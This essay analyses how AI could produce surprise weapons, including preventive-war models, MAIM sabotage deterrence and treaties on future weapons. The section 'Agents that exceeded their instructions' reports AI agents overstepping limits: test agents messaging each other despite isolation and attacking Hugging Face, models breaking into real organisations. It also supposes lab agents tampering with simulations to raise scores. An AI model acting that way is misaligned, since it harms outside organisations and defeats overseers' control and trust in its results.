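Testing can establish that a weapon works in the conditions of the test, even if nobody knows why. Suppose a sensor finds a submarine in all of 100 independent trials. Its makers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 3% of submarines in the same conditions. They still don't know how it would do in colder water, or against a decoy that an enemy designed to fool it. If they understand how the sensor works, they can predict many of the conditions in which it would fail. Otherwise they have to test each condition separately.

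People often use things they do not understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained how it works. Relying on a sensor that nobody understands is riskier, because an enemy would study it for weaknesses and might use its own AI to find a failure that the makers had missed.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In 2026 AI companies learned that their agents had taken unauthorised actions during research and testing. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation the following month found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI says it realised on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. By then the attack had been over for a week,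 and Hugging Face had already disclosed it.

Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. At both companies, the agents were pursuing a task that people had set but went beyond the limits on how to do it.

None of these agents was designing weapons, as far as anyone has reported. But a weapons laboratory would also give agents a goal, powerful tools and a score to improve. Its agents might tamper with a simulation to get a better score, or spend weeks on research that nobody had approved. A classified network would make it harder for them to reach outside computers, but would not stop this behaviour inside the laboratory. If the laboratory found out late, it might not know what the agents had discovered in the meantime.

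Generous and colleagues suggest studying uncontrolled AI on a computer with no outside connections. They also worry that developers train AI on public descriptions of methods for detecting its misbehaviour, which they compare to giving war plans to an adversary.

### Better warning methods

Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend continuous monitoring of academic papers, patents and international trade. This would have helped anticipate DeepSeek, but it would miss a secret search inside a datacentre. They also recommend red teaming, in which scientists and engineers work within a rival's resources and constraints, and even build prototypes of what it might develop. Such exercises fail if the participants know too little about the rival and assume it would act as they would. Simulating 100,000 AI agents would be even harder for a human team.

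Their advice on preparation depends less on prediction. Governments could write and rehearse response plans, and appoint an official to make leaders prepare for events that seem unlikely. After a surprise, reviewers should ask why policymakers ignored warnings, not only what intelligence analysts got wrong. These measures would mainly shorten the response. In the example of the two-year programme, preparation that cut the countermeasure from three years to one would let the defender finish just in time, even with no improvement in detection.

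### Running the search first

Generous and colleagues want the national laboratories to build an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a computing centre where large numbers of AI agents would develop new capabilities for the United States and look for possible threats before rivals found them. They think the centre offers the best hope of early warning, because nobody can know what such a search would find without running it.

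The drawback is that the centre would create the dangerous knowledge it was looking for. When an answer is easy to check, finding the threat can be almost the same as having the weapon. For example, a fast way to factor large numbers would itself be a code-breaking tool that a spy could steal. The risk is smaller with a physical weapon, because a thief would still have to test and build it.

The centre might also find different things from its rivals. Suppose ten breakthroughs are possible and each side has an independent 30% chance of finding each one. The rival would find three on average, and the American centre would have found only about one of those three. The United States would still face about two surprises, and would have made about two dangerous discoveries that its rival had not. These numbers are invented, and the overlap could be much larger if both sides used similar models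 trained on similar data. Even with little overlap, the centre's results would indicate how productive such searches are. If 100,000 agents found nothing important in a year, that would be some reassurance about a rival with similar AI.

Generous and colleagues' remark about classes of threats suggests a narrower version. The agents could look for weaknesses in existing American defences and stop once they had found good evidence of one, without designing a weapon to exploit it. This would be most useful for weaknesses that the United States could repair quickly, such as software flaws. If a repair would take ten years, the United States would get a head start on the work but would also have to keep the weakness secret for most of that time.

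## Would the prospect of a surprise make war more likely?

A state that expects its rival to field a decisive new weapon has a reason to attack first, while it still has a good chance of winning. The weapon does not have to exist, because leaders act on what they expect. But a war between nuclear powers could be so destructive that even a badly frightened government might prefer to risk facing the new weapon.

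### Why a promise of restraint may not help

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that know who would probably win could both do better by agreeing on a similar outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argued that one reason they sometimes fail to do so is the commitment problem. A state that is about to become stronger can promise not to use its strength, and may even mean it, but nothing will force it to keep the promise later. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argued that a large and rapid shift in power can therefore lead to war even if neither side is hiding anything.

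In a simple model, a declining state gains from preventive war if the expected shift in power is larger than both sides' combined losses from fighting. Suppose countries A and B dispute something worth 1 to each. A has a 0.5 chance of winning a war today, but only a 0.1 chance after B makes a weapons breakthrough. Each side would suffer losses of 0.1 from the fighting.

If A fights now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.4. If it waits, B could expect 0.9 − 0.1 from a later war, so B would not settle for less than 0.8, and A would get 0.2 at most. A therefore does better by fighting now. B would gladly promise A a share of 0.4 to avoid the war, but A knows that B could do better by breaking the promise after the breakthrough. In general, A prefers war when

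*p*₁ − *p*₂ > *c*

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are its chances of winning now and later, and *c* is the combined cost. Here the shift is 0.4 and the combined cost is 0.2.

If the breakthrough might not be real, A has to multiply the shift by the probability that it is real. A then gains from war only if 0.4 times that probability is more than 0.2, so the probability must be more than 50%.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, gives doubt of this kind as its main reason for optimism. A rival might doubt that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If the rival thought each of these three claims was 70% likely and independent of the others, it would see a 34% chance that all three were true, well below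 the threshold. At 80% each, the chance would be 51%, just above the threshold.

### How nuclear weapons change the calculation

Suppose a nuclear war would do each side harm equal to five times the value of what they are disputing. Each percentage point of nuclear risk then adds a tenth of the disputed value to their combined expected losses.

| Chance that the war turns nuclear | Combined costs | How sure A must be of B's breakthrough |
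|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | More than 50% |
| 0.5% | 0.25 | More than 63% |
| 1% | 0.30 | More than 75% |
| 1.5% | 0.35 | More than 88% |
| 2% | 0.40 | War does not pay even if A is certain |

A war between the United States and China would probably carry a nuclear risk well above 2%, so on these numbers neither would start one. But the result depends on how leaders value what they might lose. If they believed the breakthrough would end their state's independence, they might consider defeat as bad as nuclear war. Nuclear war would then be a loss of only 1 for each side, and with a 2% nuclear risk A would attack if it were more than 60% sure of the breakthrough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

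The table also assumes that B would still fear retaliation after its breakthrough. If the new weapon removed A's second-strike capability, B would expect much less harm from a later war and would concede less. If a war today carried a 2% nuclear risk, and the harm from nuclear war were again five times the value of the stakes, A would attack if it were more than 80% sure of B's breakthrough. The pressure for preventive war is therefore greatest when a state fears losing its nuclear deterrent, though the previous sections gave reasons to doubt that a rival could remove it soon.

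The few historical cases fit the idea that nuclear weapons discourage preventive attacks. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, and Israel and the United States both bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. But other things must also discourage such attacks, because the United States considered attacking the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes before either country had a bomb, and attacked neither.

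This simple calculation treats war as a winner-take-all lottery, assumes that both sides agree on the odds, and leaves out any concessions B might make before the breakthrough. It also assumes that an attack would end B's programme for good, but B might rebuild within a few years and be much more hostile. Some historians think the 1981 bombing led Iraq to start a larger, secret nuclear programme. The calculation also omits A's less destructive alternatives to war, such as stealing the technology or developing a countermeasure.

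### When nobody can see the programme

So far, we have assumed that A knows B is working on a weapon and doubts only whether the work will succeed. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, examine what happens when A cannot even observe the work. They argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a state's decision to invest in its military, which threats can influence. If A can observe the investment perfectly, the result is peace, because B knows that A would attack as soon as B started and so never invests.

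If A cannot see the investment, B may be tempted to build the weapon in secret and reveal it only once it is finished. Neither country can then settle on one policy. If A never attacked, B would build the weapon, and if B always built it, A would attack. But if A always attacked, B would gain nothing by building, and A would then have no reason to attack. In a simple model of this situation, B builds just often enough to make attacking and waiting equally good for A. With the original numbers, B builds half the time, so half of A's attacks would come when B was not building the weapon.

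This problem gets worse as the cost of war falls. If the combined cost fell from 0.2 to 0.1, A would attack once it thought there was a 25% chance that B was building. B would respond by building only a quarter of the time, so three-quarters of the attacks would be mistakes. Debs and Monteiro reach a similar conclusion and illustrate it with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States justified partly by weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

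AI research is especially hard to clear of suspicion. Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that B has a secret weapons programme, then searches for signs of one and finds none. If a programme would leave visible signs 80% of the time, as one with test ranges and factories might, A's estimate should fall to about 23%, and A would have no reason to attack. But if the programme ran inside an ordinary computing centre and would leave signs only 10% of the time, the estimate would fall only to about 57%. That is still above the 50% threshold, so A might attack even though its search found nothing. B could not easily prove its innocence without letting A see what its computers were doing.

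### How likely is an attack over AI?

Experts disagree widely about how much the prospect of a surprise would raise the risk of war. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high end of the range and Zachary Burdette, who also led RAND's study of future warfare, at the low end.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider the political consequences if AI came to match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, without addressing whether it will. They use a framework of several variables that influence pressure for preventive war and apply it to three scenarios. Judging by the condition above, the important questions would be how far and how fast power would shift, how long the advantage would last, whether an attack could prevent it and what the attacker would lose. They conclude that the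 probability of war is low in absolute terms.

They also find that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on such AI than to stop a rival from getting one. The simple condition suggests why. A state that already has the AI knows that it works, so it has less doubt about what its rival will gain, and the AI may lower the cost of an attack. Suppose the leader has a 0.9 chance of winning now and would have a 0.5 chance once the rival caught up. The shift is again 0.4, but if AI halved the combined cost to 0.1, the leader would need to be only 25% sure that the rival was catching up. The closest precedent, the American nuclear monopoly, is mildly reassuring because it ended without an attack.

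For a state that is behind, the obstacles to an attack are greater. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks as harmless as civilian computing, and they note that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself very fast. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already the most likely cause of a war between China and the United States. A government that would never start a war over a computing centre might still take greater risks in a crisis over Taiwan if it thought waiting would favour its rival.

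### Deterrence by threatening to sabotage AI

Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Under MAIM, a state that bids aggressively for sole dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Since every leading state could sabotage the others' projects, none would make such a bid. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM already describes the situation among the leading AI powers, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

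The sabotage would start quietly and escalate only if it failed. Spies would find out what a rival was building. Insiders or hackers could then damage the training process so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, a state could openly attack a computing centre's cooling systems or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the centre or threaten other targets. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make this sequence clear in advance, build computing centres far from cities, and find ways to tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones.

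This resembles the peaceful case in Debs and Monteiro's model, where the threat of attack deters a programme that everyone can see. If states could not see one another's AI projects well, MAIM would be more like the other case, in which they attack on suspicion. Much of the criticism of MAIM is about how well states could see these projects.

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, doubts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that intelligence on a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Some information would get out. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that American security is probably too weak to keep China from following technical progress inside US projects. But a rival could not tell from a model's capabilities what its owner planned to do with it.

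Mazarr also objects that there is no obvious point at which to attack. One possible red line is AI that does AI research without people, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider especially dangerous. But progress towards that point may be gradual and hard to measure. Even Anthropic relied on its own models' ratings to estimate how much of its research Claude leads, and a foreign government would have much less information. It might set the line too early and attack ordinary commercial research, or set it so late that the other side might already have the means to prevent an attack.

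That second danger leads to another objection, that the threat might encourage the race it is meant to stop. Reaching superintelligence before its rival struck could let a state protect itself against further attacks, so a state might rush or hide its work. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and Mazarr and two colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Mazarr points out that Cold War deterrence, by contrast, worked because neither side could gain by striking first.

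The last steps on the ladder are also hard to believe in. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to bombing but a weaker one to covert sabotage, which might need to reach only a few key projects. However, it is unclear whether a cyberattack could stop a major project. The developer could restore damaged software from a copy, and an attack it mistook for an ordinary fault might not deter it.

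MAIM is also limited in dealing with weapons research because it focuses on the development of more powerful AI, while a state could use a model it had already trained to search for new weapons. Sabotaging the next model would not stop that search, and destroying one computing centre would not destroy copies stored elsewhere. MAIM might therefore delay superintelligence but do little to stop slightly less capable AI from designing a new weapon.

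### Surviving a surprise instead of preventing it

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to survive whatever the race produces, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an opponent's rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is modeled on the Cold War, when each superpower feared a surprise attack less as its nuclear forces became better able to survive one.

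In the earlier example, this strategy would shrink the shift in power. If, with better defences, B's breakthrough lowered A's chance of winning to 0.35 instead of 0.1, the shift would be only 0.15. That is less than the 0.2 that A and B would together lose by fighting, so A would have no reason to attack even if it were certain of the breakthrough. Unlike MAIM, the strategy doesn't require A to know exactly what B is doing.

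Preparing for a surprise weapon is hard mainly because nobody can build a specific defence against something unknown. General measures such as spare communications, dispersed forces and better cybersecurity would help against many threats, but perhaps not against the new weapon. A rival might also think the United States was becoming more resilient so that it could attack, since a country that could survive retaliation would have less reason to fear it. Missile defence raised the same problem in the Cold War. Still, dispersing forces and hardening networks seem less provocative than preparing to sabotage a rival's industry, and they would be useful even if no surprise weapon appeared.

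Mazarr instead proposes resilience, formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects, better intelligence, and continued investment to avoid falling far behind. He thinks this would be enough because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across different fields. If he is wrong and one country gains a large lead within months, the promises would face the commitment problem described above.

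Patell and Guest look for ways to make such promises more believable. A government can make a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. But the gains from attacking might be so large that an aggressive government would accept the embarrassment, and it could pretend to be restrained until it was strong enough to attack. Even a sincere government might change its mind once it had overwhelming power, or lose office to someone more aggressive. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to destroy a rival state even if it wanted to. Many of these depend on technology that does not yet exist. They conclude that credible restraint would be difficult if everyone knew the United States was about to gain overwhelming power, but more feasible under realistic uncertainty. Even a partly believed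 promise can reduce a rival's fear enough to keep it from attacking.

### Is a long race more dangerous than a short one?

Political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of a RAND collection that the greatest danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers' uncertainty about each other's forces and intentions contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI progress is harder to observe than missiles, so a longer ambiguous period gives states more chances to misjudge one another. She concludes that faster development could be safer if governments could follow it through published tests, computing power and similar signs.

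Kreps also hopes that AGI would help prevent wars once it existed. Governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions might escalate, and might avoid some misunderstandings if their simulations produced similar results. She accepts that AI systems could make errors or reinforce false assumptions, and that a state that reveals its progress could lose out to one that does not.

Her argument is most convincing for wars that start through misunderstanding. Debs and Monteiro's model also supports her on the value of openness. But speed has a different effect from openness, and it can make a commitment problem worse. If A can already see that B will be overwhelmingly strong next year, better information only confirms its fear. A slower shift would give A time to catch up or find a countermeasure. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes in the same collection that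 racing already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. He predicted that by the end of 2027, AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

The openness that Kreps's argument requires is also least likely in a secret weapons laboratory. A state might publish its AI's scores on general tests but hide what the AI has discovered about submarines. Progress in weapons could therefore become less visible even as progress in AI becomes faster and more visible.

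### Does the race defeat its own purpose?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions of people who want the United States to race to superintelligence also imply a serious risk of war. If the first country to get superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this, China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might decide that a limited attack on computing centres or chip factories was less dangerous than letting the project succeed. Because the argument works from those assumptions, it does not depend on whether superintelligence would really be decisive.

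According to Katzke and Futerman, the United States could avoid this risk in only three ways. Its rivals might not realise what was at stake, but that contradicts an assumption behind the race. The project might stay secret, but it would probably be too large to hide. Or the rivals might expect to win the race themselves, but then the United States could not be confident of winning. Even if it won, it might lose control of the AI, or the few people who controlled the AI might gain too much power at home.

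The third way out may be close to the present situation. If the American lead is only about seven months, as Pimpale estimates, China may prefer to keep competing rather than risk a war. A close race could therefore be fairly stable until one side began to pull away. The argument is also explicitly conditional on AI giving some country a decisive advantage. Someone who doubts that it will has less reason to fear a preventive war or to race.

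Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The invented payoffs below are for one country, and only the payoff for racing alone differs between the two games.

| Country's choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
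|---|---|---|
| Restrain, in either game | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in the trust dilemma | 3 | 1 |
| Race, in the prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 1 |

In the trust dilemma, a country does better to hold back if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will too, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it does better to race however sure it is. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether winning the race alone would be better than nobody racing.

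Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from the more pessimistic game. In his basic model of the United States and China, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the two sides end up sabotaging each other. Wonder weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike each make the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when he includes risks that would harm both countries, such as misuse or loss of control of AI. As in Katzke and Futerman's analysis, these shared dangers make winning alone less attractive. Neither analysis measures how large governments think those dangers are. Even in a trust dilemma, each side would need some way to check on the other, which a later section discusses.

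### What American and Chinese officials appear to believe

Karl Mueller, who co-wrote the Rideout strategy, stresses in the RAND collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. The newsletter Import AI summarised the final version of Burdette and Demelash's study in a similar way, answering "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI" to the question of whether the AI race will make war more likely.

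American leaders often talk as if the race could have only one winner. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Rendall and colleagues also quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his claim that the United States is leading. Katzke and Futerman point out that such language can alarm rivals. They cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2024 of democracies using AI to achieve an "eternal 1991", meaning lasting dominance like that of the United States after the Soviet collapse. However, Mazarr finds that American officials expect to stay ahead, and leaders who think they are ahead have less reason to start a preventive war than leaders who think they are about to lose.

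Chinese officials appear less worried about a sudden breakthrough. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and think the spread and use of AI matter as much as having the best model. IAPS finds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear intent on racing to build it.

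Chinese military writing gives a similar impression. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals and newspapers connected with the Chinese armed forces. Most were about using AI to find and attack targets faster or to improve logistics. Few discussed escalation, loss of control of AI or the spread of weapons of mass destruction, all of which Western authors routinely raise. This suggests Chinese officers were not expecting an American wonder weapon. It may also mean they had thought little about how a crisis over AI could escalate.

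Published articles may not reflect secret planning, and Wang and colleagues warn that they may not match what the armed forces do in practice. Even the most recent articles predate the rapid progress of 2026. Some evidence suggests that Chinese views could change quickly. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the success of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that defeated the world's best players of the board game Go, as a sign of American state power. If a private company's success at a board game could have that effect, an American announcement about AI-designed weapons could cause much more alarm, even if the weapons were modest.

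The Strategic Defense Initiative shows how an imagined weapon can affect relations between nuclear powers. In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet missiles, though much of the technology it needed did not exist. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev nearly agreed to enormous cuts in nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down when Reagan refused to confine research on the shield to the laboratory. The United States never built the shield. Soviet leaders did not go to war over it, perhaps because it was many years away and their own scientists told them that countermeasures would be cheaper. A threat that seemed only a year away would have given them less time to seek such advice.

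Import AI points out that if government advisers tell leaders how powerful AI might become, they could increase the chance of an attack, but if they don't, leaders could end up learning about it in the middle of a crisis. Advisers could reduce the risk of an attack by explaining the obstacles as well as the possibilities. A leader who knows that a new sensor still needs two years of sea trials has less reason to attack this year than one who has heard only that AI has made submarines visible.

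## Do existing rules cover weapons not yet invented?

Existing rules cover some weapons that nobody has invented yet, chiefly biological and chemical ones. But no treaty bans new kinds of weapon in general, and few rules restrict the research that might produce them. Drafters cannot describe how an unknown weapon works, so they have to base a rule on something else, such as how destructive the weapon is, what its owner wants it for, which technology it uses or what tests it needs.

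| Rule works by | Main example | Unknown weapons it covers | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | The 1948 UN definition of weapons of mass destruction | Any weapon about as destructive as those it lists | Nothing by itself, but a later treaty keeps such weapons out of orbit |
| Purpose | Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions | Any germ, toxin or toxic chemical intended as a weapon | Development, production and possession |
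| Named technology | 1995 protocol on blinding lasers | Only new versions of the named weapon | Use and transfer |
| Tests | Nuclear test bans | Any nuclear explosive | Explosions, but not research |

### Weapons as destructive as the atomic bomb

In 1948 a UN commission on conventional armaments defined weapons of mass destruction to settle which weapons lay outside its remit. The definition covered atomic, radiological, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, as well as "any weapons developed in the future which have characteristics comparable in destructive effect" (quoted in UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 1990, *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons*).

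The definition has no legal effect unless a treaty uses the term. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for instance, forbids states from putting nuclear weapons or any other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. The General Assembly affirmed this obligation in December 2024 by 167 votes to four, with Russia voting against, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*.

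A definition based on destructive effect leaves out several of the weapons that could most upset the nuclear balance. A sensor that finds submarines destroys nothing. The 100,000 missile interceptors that Pimpale imagines in orbit would be legal under the Outer Space Treaty, because each could destroy little more than a missile. A cyberweapon that shut down a country's power grid might indirectly kill a great many people, but lawyers could argue for years about whether the attack was comparable to an atomic bomb.

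In 1975 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against developing or making any new type of weapon of mass destruction. Western governments objected that nobody could define or verify a ban on weapons that did not yet exist, and that such a ban might hamper civilian science. They preferred a separate agreement on each new weapon once it was identified, and UN General Assembly resolutions have mostly taken that approach.

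The UN General Assembly asks for very little in these resolutions. In *Prohibition of the development and manufacture of new types of weapons* (2017), it asks the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body of 65 states in Geneva, to keep the matter under review and, when necessary, to recommend negotiations on "identified types" of such weapons. It asks states to consider those recommendations favourably. The Assembly's 1990 resolution of the same name also asked for expert assistance, which the 2017 text does not mention. The Conference works by consensus and has not negotiated a treaty since 1996.

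Such a modest request attracts wide support. In November 2026, 177 states voted for the latest version in the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to *В ООН принята резолюция Беларуси о предотвращении появления новых видов оружия* (2026), a report by BelTA, the state news agency of Belarus, which sponsored the resolution. But the procedure is badly suited to surprise, because negotiations would begin only after somebody had identified the weapon. By then its owner might already have it in service and see no reason to give it up.

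### Germs and chemicals meant as weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is much stronger. Its members may never develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. The ban applies whatever the "origin or method of production", so it covers agents designed by AI. The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), a summary of governments' views, reports that several states feared AI could help spread weapons of mass destruction, particularly biological weapons. It stresses that existing treaties already forbid using AI for this.

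The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 works similarly. It covers any chemical whose toxicity can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that suit that purpose. The convention lists some chemicals for closer monitoring, but a chemical does not have to be listed to be illegal as a weapon. The Novichok nerve agent used in the 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, was already illegal as a weapon, though member states added agents of this family to the list only in 2019.

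Neither convention bans research as such. An early British draft of the biological convention would have banned research aimed at making prohibited weapons, but the final text bans only development and later steps. Early work on a vaccine can look like early work on a weapon, and the researchers' intent may be the only difference. If an AI system searched for harmful agents entirely on a computer, its operators could claim that the work was defensive. The biological convention has no inspectors to check such a claim, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining it.

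Rules based on purpose work best when every weapon in a class uses the same basic means of harm, such as disease or poison. A similar rule for sensors or software would be much harder to write, because nearly everything in those fields has legitimate military uses.

### Blinding lasers and missile defence

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the best-known ban on a weapon that armies had not yet widely used. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and incendiaries. The protocol bans states from using laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, or transferring them to anyone, but states may still develop and keep such weapons. It also does not cover accidental blinding by lasers that have another legitimate military use.

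Negotiators of the protocol on blinding laser weapons already knew what they were banning. A Chinese company was advertising one in 1995, the US Army was close to producing another, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had started holding expert meetings on the subject in 1989. The protocol therefore shows that states can ban a weapon before it spreads if they have several years' notice and few armies depend on it, but not that they can ban one nobody has thought of. Naming a technology too narrowly also creates loopholes, as when Germany argued in 1915 that a ban on gas projectiles did not apply to gas released from cylinders.

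The negotiators of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty tried to avoid this problem. The treaty limited US and Soviet missile defences to a few fixed sites on land. The negotiators knew that lasers or other devices might later replace interceptors and radars, so they added Agreed Statement D. If either country created a defence based on "other physical principles", specific limits on it would be subject to discussion and agreement.

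The statement caused a long dispute once the United States wanted such systems. In October 1985 the Reagan administration claimed that the treaty's ban on developing and testing defences in space applied only to the kinds of technology that existed in 1972. Under this interpretation, the United States could develop and test space lasers for the Strategic Defense Initiative and would need Soviet agreement only to deploy them.

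Critics, including several of the treaty's American negotiators, replied that the treaty defined a missile defence by its function and mentioned interceptors and radars only as the components in use at the time. They thought Statement D concerned new technology at the permitted land sites and left the ban on space systems intact. Senator Sam Nunn studied the negotiating and ratification records and concluded in 1987 that the Senate had approved the stricter interpretation. The administration followed that interpretation in practice, and President Clinton formally accepted it in 1993. The treaty's limits ceased to apply when the United States withdrew in 2002.

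New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, had a weaker clause. If one side believed a new kind of strategic weapon was emerging, it could raise the question in a joint commission. Russia maintained that its Poseidon nuclear torpedo fell outside the treaty, which expired in February 2026. Clauses like these let rivals discuss a surprise weapon, but the country that has it can keep building more during the talks.

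### Limits on testing

A test ban can cover a new weapon without describing it. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 confined its members' nuclear tests to underground sites. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban every nuclear explosion, and its preamble lists "ending the development of advanced new types of nuclear weapons" as one of the benefits. It is not in force because several states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so.

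A nuclear test ban leaves scientists free to design new warheads, simulate them and do experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. But without a full test, a government has less reason to trust that a new warhead will work. The ban therefore restrains cautious governments more than reckless ones, and radically new designs more than variations on tested ones. It would lose much of this effect if AI made simulation a reliable substitute for testing, though earlier evidence suggests that this will be hardest to achieve for the newest designs.

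States have also tried to limit missile designs by restricting flight tests. The SALT II agreement of 1979 allowed each superpower to test and deploy only one new type of light intercontinental missile. A missile could count as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or payload differed by more than 5% from an existing type. Inspectors could check these thresholds against test data, but the thresholds didn't cover guidance, so adding a revolutionary guidance system to an existing missile would not have made it a new type. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, although both countries said for several years that they would respect its limits.

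No similar treaty restricts tests of submarine sensors, drones or cyberweapons. A ban on sea trials of sensors would be hard to define because navies constantly test ordinary sonar, and a cyberweapon can be tested on a private copy of its target.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies even to weapons that no treaty mentions. In 1996 the International Court of Justice confirmed that it covers future weapons as well as past and present ones. The law forbids weapons that by nature cause unnecessary suffering, and weapons that cannot be used in a way that distinguishes military targets from civilians.

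Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon or way of fighting must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, points out that this is one of the few rules of humanitarian law that also apply in peacetime.

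According to the ICRC's guide, quoted in *The Shadowy Existence of the Weapons Review and Its Impact on Disarmament* (Dienelt, 2018), the duty to review weapons covers lethal and non-lethal weapons, weapons aimed at people or equipment, and whole weapons systems. But each state reviews its own weapons, and the protocol lets it choose the procedure. Military lawyers usually carry out the reviews, with advice from engineers and doctors.

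The vast majority of states have joined the protocol, according to the ICRC's *Legal Review of New weapons*. But the ICRC's *Review of new weapons* reports that only a few countries are known to have formal review procedures. The real number may be higher, because states do not have to announce their reviews or publish the results. The United States has not joined the protocol but has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s.

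### An AI-designed weapon under review

Suppose an AI system at a naval laboratory designs an underwater drone that uses a new kind of sensor to find submarines and then disables their propellers. Because Article 36 covers the study of a weapon, the laboratory should arguably consult lawyers when it asks the AI for designs. In practice, the lawyers might hear about the drone only when someone requests funding for a prototype.

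The lawyers would first decide what needs review. The drone is clearly a weapon, but the sensor might not need a review if the navy bought it separately. Next they would look for specific bans. A 1907 convention requires torpedoes that miss their targets to become harmless, and sets conditions for some naval mines. The lawyers would have to decide whether a drone that waits underwater for a week is a torpedo, a mine or neither.

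Then they would apply the general rules, mainly by asking whether the drone could tell a military submarine from a civilian research vessel. If it completed 300 independent trials without attacking a civilian vessel, they could be 95% confident that it would attack one in fewer than about 1% of similar encounters. They might approve it only for waters like those in the trials.

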